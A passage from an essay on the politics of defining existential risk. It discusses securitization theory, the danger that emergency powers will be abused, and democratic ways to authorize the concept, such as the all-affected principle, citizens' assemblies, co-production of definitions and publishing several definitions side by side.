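Haq's team had counted repression among the threats to human security, so by its definition a government that imprisons a woman for criticising it is a danger to her. The agreed text still recognises her right to freedom from fear, but it gives that government the main responsibility for protecting her and says that outsiders should help at its request, which it is unlikely to make on her behalf.

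The clauses on sovereignty gave dictators a way to protect themselves, and they also gave small countries an argument against stronger ones that claimed to be rescuing their people. But the concept could have been used to criticise the governments that authorized it, and they changed it to suit themselves. Governments negotiating a UN text on existential risk might similarly protect their own weapons programmes.

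### How an issue becomes a matter of security

*Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), by Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, describes how people turn an issue into a matter of security, a process it calls securitization. Someone with enough standing to be heard claims that a danger threatens the survival of something valuable, such as a state, a culture or the natural environment, and that normal politics is too slow or too weak to deal with it. If the relevant audience accepts the claim, the speaker can justify exceptional measures that people would otherwise reject.

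Suppose a health minister tells parliament that a new virus could destroy the nation and asks for the power to detain carriers without a court hearing. Until she persuades parliament, she has only attempted to securitize the virus. If it agrees, she has succeeded, even if the virus later turns out to be mild. Securitization theory explains how she won support for the measures, not whether they were justified. Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde call the danger she describes an "existential threat", meaning a threat to the survival of whatever she wants to protect, so the phrase covers far more than human extinction.

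Acceptance by an audience is much less demanding than democratic authorization. The audience is whoever the speaker needs to convince, which may be a cabinet or a few generals. Its members may also have to rely on secret information that only the speaker has. Even when the audience includes an elected legislature, the people who bear the consequences may have had no say.

In February 1942, President Roosevelt allowed the army to remove people from parts of the United States in the name of national defence. Congress backed his order with criminal penalties the following month. The army confined about 120,000 people of Japanese descent, most of them American citizens. The immigrants among them couldn't vote, because the law barred them from becoming citizens. Congress apologised and offered compensation in 1988, after a federal commission found that no military necessity justified the policy.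 The majority's representatives had approved the policy, so a vote alone would not have protected the minority.

Wæver developed the theory partly as a warning to scholars who wanted to call poverty and environmental damage security issues. He thought they had paid too little attention to how the language of enemies and emergencies might affect those subjects. *Climate Change and Global Security* (2022) lists similar fears about climate policy, including secrecy, state violence and the suspension of individual rights. But it also points out that many government agencies already treat climate change as a security issue, so it may be too late to keep the word out of climate policy.

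### Who speaks for humanity?

The Canadian political scientist Nathan Sears wanted to use the language of security to protect everyone. His *Existential Security* (2020) proposed a policy framework that would put humanity's survival first. (Ord uses "existential security" differently, for a state in which existential risk has become very low.) Sears thought that "human security" had serious limitations for dealing with threats to that survival and that "national security" could make those threats worse. A country that fears its rival's nuclear weapons may build more of its own, which can leave humanity in greater danger.

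Sears's framework covers dangers that people create and that could cause harm ranging from the collapse of civilisation to human extinction. This avoids some of the objections to Bostrom's definition, since a contented society without new technology would not be an existential threat in Sears's sense.

*Existential security* (Hobson and Corry, 2023) welcomes Sears's work as one of the first serious attempts to connect existential risk with theories of security, but still sees political dangers in it. The paper asks who would define humanity and decide how to protect it. Tom Hobson works at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, so this criticism also came partly from inside the field. He and Olaf Corry point out that powerful people have often excluded others from "humanity" or "civilisation", for instance by calling them savages. They also think talk of a single threatened humanity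 can hide how unequally people cause global dangers and suffer from them. They fear that a "hegemonic set of interests" could end up "posing as humanity".

The objection about exclusion has less force against a definition limited to extinction, because extinction would kill everyone, regardless of whom an earlier empire regarded as fully human. But people can agree that everyone should survive and still disagree about who should pay to prevent extinction and who should give up dangerous technology.

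The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 allows five countries to keep nuclear weapons for the time being, provided that they negotiate towards disarmament, and forbids its other members to acquire them. India refused to join, calling the treaty discriminatory. Nearly every other country did join, and most people are probably safer as a result. An agreement can therefore serve the interests of both humanity and the most powerful countries, which makes it hard to tell when those countries are only pretending to represent humanity.

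Hobson and Corry also object to treating a risk as a threat. In their sense, a threat is direct and looming, like an army at the border, while a risk may be uncertain and far away. Reducing a risk means changing the conditions that could someday cause harm, so a government that used emergency measures against risks could extend them to many ordinary activities. Hobson and Corry accept that a security approach might improve preparation for distant dangers, but they worry that it would go much further than anyone originally wanted.

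### Fear of extinction and emergency powers

Cremer and Kemp fear that governments would use the danger of extinction to weaken democracy. In what they call the "Stomp Reflex", leaders respond to a crisis by giving themselves more power and reducing scrutiny of their actions. The US Congress passed the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The act helped create a surveillance system whose scale became public only in 2013, through Edward Snowden's leaks. In Germany, repeated use of emergency powers helped destroy the Weimar Republic.

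Nuclear weapons are a closer parallel, since people already feared that they could end civilisation. American officials used that danger to justify extraordinary secrecy, and presidents gained the power to order a nuclear attack alone. Richard Nixon boasted that he could pick up a telephone and 70 million people would be dead in 25 minutes. Cremer and Kemp doubt that these changes made the country safer.

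They also cite a study of natural disasters which found that more people died when governments used more emergency provisions, even after allowing for the disaster's severity and size. This doesn't prove that emergency powers cause deaths, because a badly prepared government might both lose more people and rely more heavily on emergency measures.

Cremer and Kemp's most worrying example comes from within the field. In "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019), Bostrom considered what would happen if someone invented a technology that made mass destruction easy. One safeguard he proposed was worldwide surveillance in real time. Everyone might have to wear a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, while officials watched for dangerous behaviour and could send drones or police to stop it. He added that in some scenarios the system would have to exist before the technology did. His argument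 depends on such a technology being possible, but a government that wanted the surveillance anyway could easily leave that condition out. Cremer and Kemp add that the states and companies best able to run such a system are often the ones developing the most dangerous technologies.

However, governments took most of these powers without using the concept of existential risk. The Patriot Act followed an attack that killed about 3,000 people, and nuclear secrecy began decades before Bostrom coined the term. Leaders evidently don't need to invoke extinction to justify emergency powers. Invoking it might help them take more power, but the historical cases can't show how much more.

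The argument also applies to the extinction-only definition that Cremer and Kemp recommend, which would be about as useful to an aspiring dictator. "Everyone will die" is a more frightening reason to postpone an election than "we may fail to reach technological maturity".

### When governments do too little

Ignoring a real danger also harms people, and those who die can't object. Sears thought that governments usually failed to do enough for humanity's survival. In his doctoral dissertation, summarised in the memorial post *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, he studied attempts to control atomic energy, biological weapons and artificial intelligence. He found that rivalry between great powers tends to defeat such efforts, because each government fears the others more than it fears a catastrophe that would harm them all. *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats* (2024) reports that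 no attempt to treat nuclear weapons or climate change as a security threat to all of humanity has succeeded.

In 1946 the American delegate Bernard Baruch told the UN that it had to choose "between the quick and the dead". He proposed an international authority to control dangerous nuclear activities. The United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working, and no country could veto the punishment of violators. The Soviet Union wanted a ban on the weapons first and suspected the plan would preserve America's monopoly. The talks failed, and by the 1980s the world had more than 60,000 nuclear warheads.

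This episode supports both sides. Sears could say that national rivalry stopped governments from protecting humanity. Hobson and Corry could say that the Soviets had reason to suspect that Baruch's appeal to everyone's survival served a national interest. If so, better protection for weaker or mistrustful parties might have made agreement more likely, and the two concerns are less opposed than they look.

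Governments agreed to ban biological weapons in 1972, but the treaty included no system of inspections. The Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme, and in 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Inspections might have exposed the programme in time, though they would also have intruded on national sovereignty and required more than voluntary promises.

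Governments can also reduce global dangers without suspending normal politics. They agreed in 1987 to phase out chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and every UN member eventually joined the treaty. By 2011 NASA had used ordinary congressional funding to find more than 90 percent of the near-Earth asteroids wider than a kilometre. Neither effort needed emergency powers, though they also did not require rival armies to give up their most valuable weapons. For nuclear weapons, *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security* (2025) recommends a "common security" arrangement between the great powers, which would rely on restored relations between governments instead of greater control over citizens.

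### How "existential risk" could gain state power

The comparison between security and existential risk describes the present poorly. When Nitze's group widened the meaning of security, the US government already had an army, intelligence agencies and a system of official secrets, whereas Bostrom could only try to persuade his readers. The two terms do have something in common, since Gasper calls "security" a prioritising term and Bostrom wanted to make existential risk a global priority.

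The comparison is more useful as a warning, because a legislature could fairly easily give "existential risk" legal force. The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 put the term into American law, but it mainly required assessments and plans. A law that let officials declare an existential emergency and then detain people or seize property would be more dangerous, especially if they could keep the evidence secret. RAND published its assessment for the Act, so outsiders could question its thresholds, but they could not have questioned an estimate that only the president's advisers were allowed to read.

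Once a definition triggers such powers, its exact wording matters. Since 1977 American presidents have been able to freeze foreign assets after declaring an emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad to national security, foreign policy or the economy. Suppose Congress added existential risk to that list. If the law defined it as extinction, a president would have to claim that something abroad might kill everyone. If the law defined it as the loss of humanity's potential, a president could freeze the money of a peaceful foreign movement that wanted the world to give up new technology, on the grounds that it was promoting one of Ord's "desired dystopias", even if it threatened nobody's life.

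Such an emergency would also be hard to end. Jimmy Carter declared a national emergency in November 1979, during the Iranian hostage crisis. The hostages came home in January 1981, but presidents have renewed the emergency every year for more than four decades. The chance of human extinction will never fall to zero, so a president who wanted to keep emergency powers over existential risk would always have a reason to renew them.

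## What could democratic authorization of a risk concept look like?

If a legislature attached emergency powers to existential risk, the country's citizens would have good reason to demand a say in what the term meant. But human extinction would affect every country, and many of the measures against it would also affect people abroad. A mandate from one country's voters might therefore not be enough, and it is hard to say whose mandate would be sufficient.

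### Who would have to agree?

A group can't vote on who belongs to it until someone has decided who may vote, which political theorists call the boundary problem. Frederick Whelan argued in 1983 that a group therefore can't settle its membership democratically. The philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö disagrees. In *Future People, the All Affected Principle, and the Limits of the Aggregation Model of Democracy* (Tännsjö, 2007), he suggests drawing 15 people at random and letting them choose, by majority, who should write the constitution. But someone would still have to decide which population to draw the 15 from.

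The best-known answer is the all-affected principle, which gives everyone affected by a decision some influence over it. *The All-Affected Principle* (Fung and Gray, 2024) traces it to a maxim in Justinian's code of Roman law: "What touches all similarly must be approved by all." The political scientist Robert Dahl revived the idea in 1970. He thought it was probably the best general principle of inclusion anyone would find, but its implications troubled him. A friend in Latin America had told him, half seriously, that people there should vote in U.S. elections because the results affected them so much.

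Robert Goodin, another political theorist, thinks the principle reaches even further. Whom a decision affects depends on what the deciders choose, which depends on who they are. Suppose a council can build a waste incinerator in the north of a town or in the south. Even if it chooses the north, southerners need a vote too, because they would have breathed the smoke if the vote had gone the other way. So do the people who would have gained from a recycling plant that nobody put on the agenda. Goodin concludes that everyone whom a decision might affect should have a vote on it, through representatives, which in practice could mean the whole world voting on almost everything.

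Hultin Rosenberg (2020), in *The All-Affected Principle Reconsidered*, finds that implausible and proposes a narrower rule, under which a state's voters should include everyone affected by the foreseeable consequences of decisions the state has the legal authority and the capacity to take.

If publishing a definition of existential risk counts as a decision at all, Goodin's version might require Bostrom to seek the approval of all humanity. The narrower version requires nothing of him, because a philosopher has no legal authority. It does apply to a legislature that writes the term into law. If that law let a president freeze the assets of foreigners whom he accused of threatening humanity's potential, those foreigners would have a claim to influence the definition, as would the country's citizens.

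Fung and Gray point out that people can have influence without a vote, for example by speaking at a hearing, or because the law obliges officials to consider how a decision will affect them. People with more at stake can also have more influence, as when a school's parents have more say in running it than its neighbours do. In its most modest use, the principle is a "tripwire" that alerts us when a decision harms people who had no influence over it. Some theorists apply the principle to foundations and agenda-setting as well as to governments. On this reading, a foundation that made a whole field adopt one definition would owe other people a hearing, though not necessarily a referendum.

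Existing voters are not very reliable judges of whom else to include. In a chapter of *Studies on the boundary problem in democratic theory* (Bowman, 2022), Goodin recalls that middle-class Britons who won the vote in 1832 were reluctant to extend it to workers. A national referendum on the meaning of existential risk would leave the choice to people with a similar interest in excluding foreigners from the vote.

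### People who may never exist

The all-affected principle seems to give future people a say too, but Tännsjö argues that it doesn't require us to include those in the distant future, because our decisions don't affect them in the ordinary sense.

Tännsjö's argument relies on an observation by Derek Parfit. Major policies change where people work, whom they meet and when they have children, and so which people are born. After three centuries, nobody in a community would have existed if it had chosen a different policy. Suppose a government buries nuclear waste carelessly, and in 2400 the waste makes people ill, though their lives are still worth living. Under a careful policy these people would never have existed, so the careless policy has not left them worse off. Tännsjö thinks the careless policy could still be wrong, but that it harmed no particular person whose interests a representative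 could have defended. He adds that future people can't hold a representative responsible.

One could reply that a person can have a complaint without being worse off. Someone who falls ill in 2400 could say that she had a right to clean water, whatever else would have happened. But this reply applies only to people who will exist, and doesn't show that the people whom extinction prevents from existing have any rights. In *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles*, Parfit writes that the hardest questions arise when our choices change how many people will exist, and extinction is the most extreme case.

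Gustaf Arrhenius, in another chapter of the volume that Bowman edited, works out what would happen if possible people did have representatives. He imagines a "guardian angel" for each of them, who votes for whatever is best for that person. Each vote is weighted by how much that person stands to gain or lose.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that eight billion living people could each gain 5 units of well-being from a technology that would leave them unable to have children. If they gave it up, another 100 billion people would live, each with a well-being of 50. If existing can be better for a person than never existing, the guardian angels cast votes worth 5,000 billion against the technology and the living cast votes worth 40 billion for it, so the living lose by 125 to 1. But many philosophers deny that existence can be better or worse for someone than non-existence. If they are right,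 the angels have nothing at stake, so their votes carry no weight and the living get the technology.

Arrhenius shows that the first method of voting ranks outcomes exactly as total utilitarianism does. It therefore ranks a population whose lives are barely worth living above a smaller one whose lives are excellent, if the first population is large enough. He notes that one can see this as a reason to reject such representation or as a new argument for total utilitarianism.

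The organisers of any vote on the definition of existential risk would have to take a side in population ethics before it began. This is awkward for critics who complain that total utilitarianism got into the definition without a mandate. Giving every possible person a vote would bring it back in and let it control every other policy too, but excluding possible people would leave the decision to the living, who can profit from dangers that fall mostly on others.

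A more modest method is to ask living people to speak for future people. In 2015 the Japanese town of Yahaba held discussions in which some groups of residents spoke as themselves and others imagined living there in 2060. The groups speaking for 2060 were more willing to favour difficult projects with distant benefits. The exercise made present residents consider people they might otherwise have forgotten, although nobody from 2060 had authorized anything.

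### Agreement among states

Governments have already negotiated a vocabulary for disasters. In June 2015 the UN General Assembly set up a working group to update the UN disaster office's 2009 terms and choose indicators for measuring progress. States nominated the experts, who elected a chair and met three times in Geneva, with informal consultations in between. The UN General Assembly's *Report of the open-ended intergovernmental expert working group on indicators and terminology* (2016) says that campaign groups, local governments, companies and scientists also contributed. The Assembly endorsed the terms without a vote on 2 February 2017, in a resolution with the same title (UN General Assembly, 2017).

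The experts acknowledged the role of values, noting that people "do not necessarily share the same perceptions of risk" and that how much risk is acceptable depends on political and cultural conditions as well as technical ones. They also defined a disaster as a serious disruption "at any scale", so a flood that overwhelms one village counts.

Other passages protect governments. The definition of "hazard" leaves out armed conflict and social instability. A note under "build back better", which means rebuilding more safely, says that "societal" does not mean any country's political system. Each government decides which of its infrastructure counts as critical and may use its own methods to calculate losses.

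Leaving out war was probably sensible for officials who deal with floods and earthquakes, since other bodies of law cover armed conflict. But a vocabulary for existential risk that left out war would omit nuclear war. Governments that worried about the word "societal" would also be unlikely to agree to call a permanent dictatorship a catastrophe. As with human security, they would probably authorize a concept only after removing whatever could embarrass them.

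The process was inexpensive and gave officials in different countries a common language, but it gave ordinary people very little control. A Jamaican who disliked the definition of "hazard" could in theory have voted against the government that nominated the expert who accepted it, but it is hard to imagine the definition deciding an election.

### Citizens' assemblies

A citizens' assembly bypasses governments and draws its members from the public by lot. Cremer and Kemp point out that assemblies on climate change have recommended far-reaching policies, including laws against "ecocide", the mass destruction of nature. They also suggest assemblies in which people from around the world discuss the futures they want.

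The French climate convention of 2019 and 2020 shows that such a body can influence legislation without controlling it. Its 150 members produced 149 proposals, at a cost of more than €5 million. President Emmanuel Macron had promised to pass them on "without filter", but he rejected three, and the government and parliament weakened many others. Parliament did create an offence of ecocide, though a milder one than the members wanted.

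A case from South Australia is closer to existential risk because it involved a danger lasting many thousands of years. In 2016 a royal commission recommended that the state consider storing other countries' high-level nuclear waste for profit. The government asked a jury of more than 300 residents to study the idea for six days. Two thirds rejected it under any circumstances. They doubted the economic forecasts, did not trust the government to manage the project, and objected that Aboriginal people had not consented. The government dropped the plan the following year. The jurors raised questions about trust and consent that a calculation of radiation doses would not have covered, but the waste stayed in the countries that already had it.

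In 2021 the Global Assembly tried the method on a world scale, with 100 people from places chosen by a lottery weighted by population. They discussed the climate crisis online and presented a non-binding declaration at the UN conference in Glasgow.

A group of 100 people can reflect humanity's nationalities and incomes quite well but easily miss its rarer opinions, which matters for a definition meant to cover everyone's future. If 1 percent of people hold a view, a random group of 100 has about a 37 percent chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of including none of them.

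The question put to an assembly also affects its answer. Members asked how best to protect humanity's long-term potential would have to accept the disputed concept before answering. A better question would describe several futures, such as the stable society without new technology, and ask which would be nearly as bad as extinction. Researchers could then write a definition that fits the answers, and the members could check it.

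An assembly of this kind would be affordable. Climate Assembly UK, which had 108 members, cost about £520,000 in 2020. But two charitable foundations paid most of this, and an assembly on existential risk would probably also need philanthropic money. Funders could appear to be buying approval for their own concept. They could reduce this suspicion by letting critics help choose the question and the expert witnesses.

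Even a well-run citizens' assembly would not clearly provide a mandate. Its members resemble the public, but the public did not choose them and cannot remove them. Its approval would fully count as authorization only if an elected body had agreed beforehand to be bound by the assembly's decision.

### Writing the definition together

The philosopher Anna Alexandrova and the well-being researcher Mark Fabian think the public should be involved earlier, when researchers are still deciding what to measure. Their 2022 article, "Democratising Measurement", discusses "thick" concepts, which both describe and evaluate. "Well-being" is one, because anyone who says a person has it is also saying that her life is going well in some respect.

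Alexandrova and Fabian argue that when a measure of such a concept will guide public policy, researchers should make the value judgment together with the people who have a stake in it. They call this co-production. The alternatives they consider are that researchers make the judgment themselves, or treat the concept as a technical term and ignore what it means to everyone else. They tried co-production with Turn2us, a British charity that helps people in financial hardship. Academics, the charity's staff and people who had experienced hardship worked out together what "thriving" should mean for the charity's work.

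"Existential catastrophe" is also a thick concept when it refers to lost potential. RAND used the first approach by limiting the term to extinction, and Bostrom used the second by tying potential to technological maturity, but hardly anyone has tried the third.

Co-production shapes a concept's content more than a vote does, because participants can add what experts overlooked. People from the Marshall Islands, where the United States tested nuclear weapons and rising seas now threaten the land, might ask why the permanent loss of a whole people's homeland doesn't count as existential. Researchers might still have good reasons to reserve the category for humanity as a whole, but they would have to explain those reasons.

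The method takes time, and it works best when the affected group is small enough to identify. Turn2us knew roughly who its measure was for. A definition of existential risk concerns everyone, so whoever picked the participants would greatly influence the result.

### Several definitions side by side

People who can't agree on one definition can publish several. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics, for example, publishes six measures of unemployment each month. The official rate counts only people who are available for work and have recently looked for it or are waiting for a former employer to call them back. The broadest adds people who have given up looking and part-time workers who want full-time jobs, and it is always much higher.

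A report on existential risk could do the same. Using invented figures, it might put the chance this century at 2 percent for human extinction alone, 3 percent if unrecoverable collapse of civilisation is included, 6 percent if permanent dictatorship is added, and 9 percent if permanent technological stagnation is added as well. A minister who doesn't regard stagnation as a catastrophe could use the 6 percent figure. Similarly, Cremer and Kemp say the field should separate risks that are threats under a broad range of values from those that are threats only under a particular view of humanity's potential.

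This doesn't require a global vote, and it lets readers apply their own values instead of the researchers'. Researchers would have to do little more than some extra work and accept a less dramatic headline. The categories would need to be ordered carefully, and someone who fears stagnation but not dictatorship would need the separate figures as well as the running total.

The unemployment figures also show the method's main weakness. Newspapers nearly always report the official rate, so the choice of headline figure matters more than the existence of five others. And someone has to decide which definitions to include. A list written entirely by people who admire advanced technology might omit a definition that counts the replacement of humanity by posthumans as a catastrophe.

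### Can humanity decide later?

In *The Precipice*, Ord proposes postponing the question until humanity has brought existential risk down and can keep it low. Humanity would then begin a "Long Reflection", a patient discussion, open in principle to everyone, of what its potential is and which future to choose. Until then, the definition would protect the whole range of possible futures instead of anyone's favourite.

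Cremer and Kemp object that this is circular, because nobody can tell when the threats to our potential are gone without already knowing what that potential is. They also doubt that humanity can become safe without choosing between values along the way. Slowing down technology, for example, looks dangerous to a transhumanist but prudent to someone else. People fought bitterly over how much freedom to give up for safety during COVID-19, a much smaller crisis. Cremer and Kemp also ask who "we" are when Ord writes that once humanity is safe "we will have time to think".

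Ord's defenders can answer that some outcomes are bad on almost any view. We can know that a nuclear winter would be terrible without knowing what makes a life go best, just as a doctor can treat a poisoned patient without knowing the patient's goals in life. Cremer and Kemp grant this point and suggest starting with dystopias that most moral theories would reject, since identifying these would be easier than agreeing on a good future.

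Defenders could go further and define an existential catastrophe as anything that would permanently prevent humanity from holding the Long Reflection. Extinction would count, as would a dictatorship that suppressed free discussion forever. The stable society without new technology would not count, as long as its members could still debate whether to change. This definition would largely avoid the circularity, because people can tell whether a discussion is possible without knowing how it will end.

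A temporary definition would not be neutral, though. It rests on the view that open discussion is the right way to settle humanity's future, which someone who believes God has already settled it may reject. It also leaves open what people may do in the meantime. If some parents altered their children's genes in ways that spread through the population, later generations could discuss whether that had been wise but could not easily undo it. If a government banned such changes for 500 years while the discussion went on, it would be imposing one side's preference on 20 generations. A temporary definition would therefore need as much democratic control as a permanent one, and perhaps more, since nobody knows how long it would last.

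### Does existential risk count against democracy?

All these proposals assume that more democracy would be an improvement. The philosophers J. Joseph Porter and Adam Gibbons question this assumption in *Existential Risk and Equal Political Liberty* (2024). They use John Rawls's theory of justice, which usually supports democracy, to argue that existential risk gives us a reason not to require democracy.

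Rawls imagined people choosing the basic principles of their society from an "original position", in which they don't know their own wealth, talents, religion or generation. He thought they would insist on equal basic liberties, including an equal right to vote. Porter and Gibbons reply that such people would also be very worried about existential risk, since they might belong to a generation that earlier ones had endangered. They would therefore hesitate to require any political system that might handle the danger badly.

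Porter and Gibbons argue that democracy might be such a system, for reasons that political scientists have studied at length. A single vote almost never decides an election, so most voters have little incentive to learn about complicated issues or correct their biases. Politicians want to win the next election, so they favour benefits that voters will see soon. Most existential risks are complex, improbable in any one year and easy to put off.

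Porter and Gibbons want to allow experiments with other political systems that protect freedom of conscience, fair opportunity and the other basic liberties. Such a system might give well-informed citizens more political power, for example, or replace elections with a lottery. They claim only that nobody knows whether democracy is best at preventing catastrophe, not that it is worse, and they accept that other considerations, such as citizens' self-respect, might outweigh this one.

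They also redefine existential risk to suit Rawls's theory. In their definition, an existential catastrophe permanently destroys humanity's ability to develop and use two "moral powers": the capacity for a sense of justice and the capacity to form and pursue an idea of a good life. Extinction and permanent oppression both qualify. The stable society without new technology presumably doesn't, because its members could still be just and pursue their own ideals. This is good evidence that a definition can cover more than extinction without relying on total utilitarianism or transhumanism. But it still contains values, and no public has authorized it either, unless hypothetical agreement counts as authorization.

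A democrat can accept the definition but reject the argument. Porter and Gibbons use "democracy" to mean equal and universal suffrage, so they count government by lottery as an alternative to it. Landemore, whose idea of democracy Cremer and Kemp adopt, considers assemblies chosen by lot democratic. Some of the experiments Porter and Gibbons want are therefore quite close to what the critics want.

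Porter and Gibbons's other experiments could be hard to reverse. If a country takes votes away from its less informed citizens and the results are bad, those citizens can't vote to reverse the change. Porter and Gibbons would permit political inequality only where it benefits everyone, including people with less power, but the people with more power would judge whether it did. Permanent oppression is one of the catastrophes Porter and Gibbons want to avoid, and a system that makes it easier for rulers to entrench themselves increases that risk.

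Existing dictatorships aren't encouraging either. Porter and Gibbons don't deny that today's democracies outperform them, but they suspect that liberal institutions such as independent courts account for much of the difference, and that an untried liberal system without equal votes might do even better. That is possible, but in most liberal countries people can also protect their liberties by voting out a government that threatens them.

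Voters' ignorance is a weaker reason to deny them a say over the concept of existential risk than over policy. Someone who has never studied virology will probably be bad at estimating the chance that an engineered virus escapes, but she needs much less technical knowledge to judge whether a billion years of peace without new inventions would be a catastrophe.

### Dissent, neglected causes and a missing public

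Someone who trusts voters may still oppose a mandate because majorities can suppress unpopular research without banning it. In 1996 the US Congress forbade the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention to use injury-prevention funds to "advocate or promote gun control", and redirected the money the agency had been spending on gun-injury research. Federal support for such research almost disappeared for more than two decades. A legislature that had approved one definition of existential risk could likewise deny funding to researchers who used another.

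The democratic answer is to require a mandate only for official uses, such as laws and national risk registers, and to leave journals and universities alone. Queloz and Bieber's three checks on professions that control their vocabulary would fit this arrangement well. Elections can also correct this kind of mistake, though slowly. Congress resumed funding research on gun violence at the end of 2019, whereas researchers who lose a private foundation's support cannot vote to restore it.

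Others worry about neglected causes. A cause is neglected because most people have not made it a priority, so a funder who needed everybody's consent could rarely support one. In the 1950s, the American government would not fund the research behind the contraceptive pill, and some states still banned contraceptives. The heiress Katharine McCormick paid for much of that research, which a public assembly might well have refused to approve.

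But few democrats would demand consensus on every grant, and Cremer and Kemp mainly want public approval for policies. Similarly, McCormick needed nobody's permission to fund research on the pill, but the manufacturer needed approval from a public agency, the Food and Drug Administration, before it could sell the pill as a contraceptive. Donors could likewise fund research on whatever futures they feared, as long as governments obtained public approval before acting on that research. But research that is dangerous in itself, such as work on deadlier viruses, needs control at an earlier stage.

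The most practical difficulty is that no global electorate or parliament exists to give a mandate, and a UN seat may represent more than a billion people or about ten thousand. If a concept needed humanity's authorization, nobody could use it officially, and governments might delay preparing for a pandemic while they waited.

Defenders of democratic authorization can reply that partial control is better than none. In 2022, the US Congress could authorize its own use of "existential risk", even though it could not speak for Peru. Countries can then hear from foreigners whom their policies affect. A treaty signed in Espoo, Finland, in 1991 requires governments to notify and consult their neighbours about projects likely to do serious environmental damage across a border, and to let the public in those countries comment. A government could have at least the same duties to the rest of the world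 if it planned to block sunlight to cool the planet or allow experiments that could start a pandemic.
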